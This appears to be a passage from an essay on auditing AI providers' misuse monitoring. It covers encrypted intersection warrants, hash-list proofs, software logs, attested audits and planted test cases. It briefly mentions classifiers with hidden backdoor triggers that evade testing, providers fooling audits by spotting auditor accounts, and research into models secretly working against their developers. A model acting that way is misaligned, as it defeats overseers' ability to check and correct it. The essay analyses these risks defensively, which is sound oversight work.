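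In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014), the computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum proposed a way to find one phone in a set of records without exposing the others. Their 2016 paper, *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, describes the method again and adds a faster version. The records are stored in a repository, encrypted so that several government agencies must cooperate to read them. The encryption uses fresh randomness for each entry, so the same phone number looks different each time it appears.

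A small example of the account-matching protocol has two agencies and keeps only the remainder of each result after division by 23. The agencies' secret keys are 2 and 3, and their joint public key is 9, the remainder of 2²⁺³. To encrypt the phone number 4, the software picks a random *r* and stores the remainders of 2ʳ and 4 × 9ʳ. If *r* is 4 at the first bank and 6 at the second, the same phone number produces two records that look unrelated.

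| | First bank's record | Second bank's record |
|---|---|---|
| In the repository | 16 and 1 | 18 and 12 |
| After the first agency | 2 and 6 | 13 and 9 |
| After the second agency | 6 | 6 |

For the first record, the first agency raises 16 to the power of its key, 2, and gets 3. It then removes its layer of encryption by dividing 1 by 3, which gives 8 here because 3 × 8 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. It raises both 16 and 8 to a temporary secret exponent, 3, and passes on the results, 2 and 6. The second agency does the same with its key, 3, and a temporary exponent, 7, but needs to keep only the second number.

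Both records now read 6, so the agencies can see that one phone was near both banks, but not which phone. To find out, each agency has to undo its own temporary exponent, which turns the 6 back into 4. They do this only for codes that appear in every set. If there are far more matches than they expected, any one agency can delete its exponent, so that nobody learns any of the numbers until the agencies agree on a narrower warrant.

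The original program took 116 minutes to process 150,000 encrypted records in a test where three servers represented the agencies. The 2016 version took 10.5 minutes, which is negligible in an investigation that lasts days.

Segal and colleagues also designed a way to collect a suspect's contacts in encrypted form. If each person phones 30 others, a search three calls out from a suspect covers 27,000 people. Many of the links are meaningless, for example because both people ordered from the same pizza place. The agencies would therefore decrypt only those contacts who also appear in another set, such as people whose phones were near a crime.

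The protocol protects bystanders' names, but it still searches their records. Civil liberties groups object to such searches even if nobody reads the results. NYCLU's *End Dragnet Warrants that Trap Innocent New Yorkers* argues that a warrant should be narrow and rest on probable cause, and that being near a place or typing a certain search term is not enough. Segal and colleagues accept that governments will search large datasets, but want the procedure to be public even when the details of an investigation are secret. Their safeguard depends on the agencies' willingness to refuse one another. Three departments under the same minister might never refuse, which is a reason to give one of the keys to a court.

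### The same order sent to AI companies

Suppose someone has tampered with a town's water supply. Notes found at the scene suggest that he asked one AI provider about pump controllers, a second about the town's water company and a third about remote-access software. An intersection order could require each provider to submit an encrypted list of users who had asked the relevant question, and reveal only the users on all three lists.

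The providers would need a common identifier. A phone has the same number at every tower, but this man may have used three email addresses, and customers often send a provider only a pseudonym.

They would also need to define the question the same way. Phone records show whether a phone connected to a tower at a given hour, but deciding whether somebody asked "about pump controllers" takes judgment, so each provider would have to run the same classifier over all its stored conversations. This search is more intrusive than looking up a time and a place, even if police never see the text.

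A provider could also search only conversations that still exist. If it keeps logs for 30 days, it could search the last 30 days. It would have nothing to search under ordinary zero data retention, or if the chatbot runs in an enclave and saves no conversations. If customers hold the logs, a search would require either an order to every customer whose users might be relevant or a way for the provider's software to search all of those customers' storage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a way to do the latter.

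The last requirement is that the intersection be small enough to be useful. It can be much larger than chance would predict, because people's interests overlap. Suppose ten million people use all three services, and 1 in 1,000 asked the first question, 1 in 1,000 the second and 1 in 100 the third. Chance alone would put an average of 0.1 innocent people on all three lists. But if the ten million include 2,000 water engineers, each with a 50% chance of having asked each question, about 250 of them will be on all three lists along with the attacker. An agency that expected one name and saw 251 matches should delete its exponent.

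Investigators write an order like this after the harm, so unlike most of the detectors in earlier cases, it can describe a kind of misuse that had no category while it was happening. It can't prevent the first case, though, and it depends on investigators finding out what the offender asked the AI.

### Checks that need no user content

An auditor can test much of a monitoring system without seeing anybody's conversations. The best-developed methods are for lists of known images. After the dispute over Apple's plan, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, proposed three checks that would work while the list stays secret:

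- Outside groups can certify that they have approved the list.
- The operator can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it.
- Users can be sure of eventually hearing about it if their content matched by mistake.

The second check addresses the fear that a government might add a photograph of a protest to the list. In the same small arithmetic, suppose the operator's secret exponent is 7 and the list contains one image, number 4, disguised as 8. A newspaper asks about a protest photograph whose number is 9. The operator raises 9 to the power 7 and publishes the result, 4. The disguised list contains only 8, so the photograph is not on it.

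The operator could cheat by using a different exponent for the newspaper's photograph, but a short exchange rules this out. The operator has already published 2⁷, which leaves 13. To keep the 7 secret during the exchange, it picks a random number, 3, and publishes 2³ = 8 and 9³, which leaves 16. The newspaper replies with a random challenge, 2. The operator answers with 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which counts as 6 because multiples of 11 drop out of exponents here. The newspaper checks that 2⁶ equals 8 × 13² (both leave 18) and that 9⁶ equals 16 × 4² (both leave 3). An operator who had used a different exponent could pass for at most one of the eleven possible challenges, and a real system has far too many possible challenges for the operator to guess.

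Asking the operator to prove that an image's hash is not on the list would also expose an abuse image that had been altered to have the same hash as a protest photograph, because the operator could not give that proof for the photograph. But this works only if somebody thinks to ask about that photograph. The operator also can't answer questions about every image, because offenders would use the service to find out which of their own pictures are on the list.

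A public log of enclave software helps prevent the operator from secretly running a special version for one person. The log stores a fingerprint of every version, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps combining the results in pairs until one value remains. Changing or removing an old entry changes that final value, and 20 intermediate values are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a log of a million. If phones connect only to software in the log, the operator has to list a special version publicly before phones will connect to it. Observers also need to compare final values, in case the log's operator shows different people different logs.

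A fingerprint does not reveal what a program does. To test a model without sharing it or the test questions, the provider and auditor can put both in an enclave, so that the provider can't train on the questions and the auditor doesn't get a copy of the model. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs safety tests on a Llama 3.1 model this way (*Attestable Audits*, 2025). Attestation ties the score to a particular model and set of tests. A misuse classifier would be easier to test than a chatbot because it is smaller and its answers are short.

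### Planted test cases

Those methods test parts of the system. To test the whole system, an auditor can open ordinary-looking accounts, send requests that should trigger an alert, and count how many do. If the auditor plants 100 cases and the provider catches 60, the true detection rate for cases of that kind is probably between 50% and 69%. The auditor can also measure how long an alert takes to reach a person and whether that person acts on it.

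False alarms are much harder to measure. For half of the alerts to be right in the earlier example with 10 million interactions, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 111,000 harmless interactions. To show with 95% confidence that a detector is that good, an auditor would have to run about 333,000 harmless conversations through it without a false alarm. Any invented conversations would also have to resemble real ones, including those with the nurses and security consultants who trigger most false alarms.

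Planted cases suit private chatbots especially well, because testers can always see what happens to their own requests even though nobody can read other users' refused ones. A team that sent new phrasings of malware requests every week would notice when the classifier began to miss them, something the operator can't learn from its users' traffic. Where customers hold the logs, the tester would need a customer's help, because the detailed alerts go to the customer. The exercise would then test the customer's staff as well as the provider's software.

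A provider could cheat if it recognised the auditor's accounts. New accounts paid for with a card from the auditor's bank would be easy to spot, so the accounts should be months old and bought under several names. Testing for divided misuse requires many such accounts at more than one company.

Planted cases can partly test whether a provider catches novel misuse, provided the tester invents the misuse and does not tell the provider beforehand. Microsoft's researchers did something similar when they redesigned toxins to get past DNA screening. But the result depends on the tester's imagination, and a provider that catches 90% of invented schemes might miss the next real one entirely.

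### Assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors are starting work at OpenAI, but mainly on risks other than customer misuse. The four organisations that OpenAI named in November 2026 will look first at "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", according to company text quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. None of these tasks covers how well OpenAI catches customers who misuse its models, so the first round probably won't examine the software that reads customer-held logs.

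Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows what one company will accept from an auditor. Transluce gets six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and selected internal tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff, can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report, and bars Transluce from publishing results on models that only OpenAI uses. Transluce keeps editorial control, takes no payment, and may tell readers what OpenAI refused and how that affected the report's conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version of the report.

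Apollo's terms also bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who say the company's new safety programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

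Assessors may learn more about misuse monitoring by talking to employees than by getting access to the software. A dozen people at OpenAI knew about the account in the Tumbler Ridge case. An assessor who tested only the classifier would have found that it worked, since it flagged the account.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of advanced models to have independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But if auditors check only whether a company follows its own published safety plan, a company with a weak detector could pass by describing the detector accurately.

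### The agreed program with the wrong purpose

The system could be looking for the wrong things even if every technical check succeeds: outside groups have certified the list, the enclave runs the logged program, and the classifier catches 90% of the planted cases.

A list can be wrong because it leaves things out. Thousands of redesigned toxins got past the DNA screening tools even though the tools ran as intended, and a proof that they were using the agreed list would still have been true. Certification has the same limit, since the groups that approve a list can vouch for its entries but not for its completeness.

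Someone could also widen a classifier's purpose, which is harder to detect than adding to a list. An auditor can keep a fixed set of lawful prompts, about protests, abortion or a company's finances, and run them through every new version. If none of 3,000 such prompts raises an alarm, probably fewer than about one in 1,000 prompts of that kind would. But a classifier can be trained to react to one unusual phrase, such as the name of a leaked document, and ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a hidden trigger can be impossible in practice to find by testing alone.

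A government may not need to change the software. It could order a company to hand over every alert in an existing category, or to treat a banned political group as a violent one when staff review the flags. In a harmless example of the same approach, OpenAI changed its threshold for referring users to the police by giving its reviewers new criteria, and that change might not have appeared in a log of its software.

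Protection against this has to come mostly from law. De Mello Barreto suggests limiting automated scanning to defined signs of catastrophic misuse and deleting the data after a set period. Police could not use the data for anything else, even if they came across another crime, and people could sue if a company or the government misused it. Independent boards would review patterns of monitoring. He thinks US courts might require such safeguards anyway, because conversations with AI reveal much more than the bank records that an older Supreme Court ruling let the government require banks to keep.

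Published statistics would help the boards and everyone else. If a provider reported every month how many alerts it had in each category and how many it sent to each country's police, a new category or a sudden increase would at least prompt questions. These totals contain no user content and take almost no work to produce.

If a statute limits monitoring to the kinds of misuse it defines, staff can't follow up a strange pattern that fits none of the definitions. If the law let them investigate whatever seemed harmful, they could pursue a new kind of fraud as soon as they noticed it, but a government could also use that discretion to have them investigate its critics.
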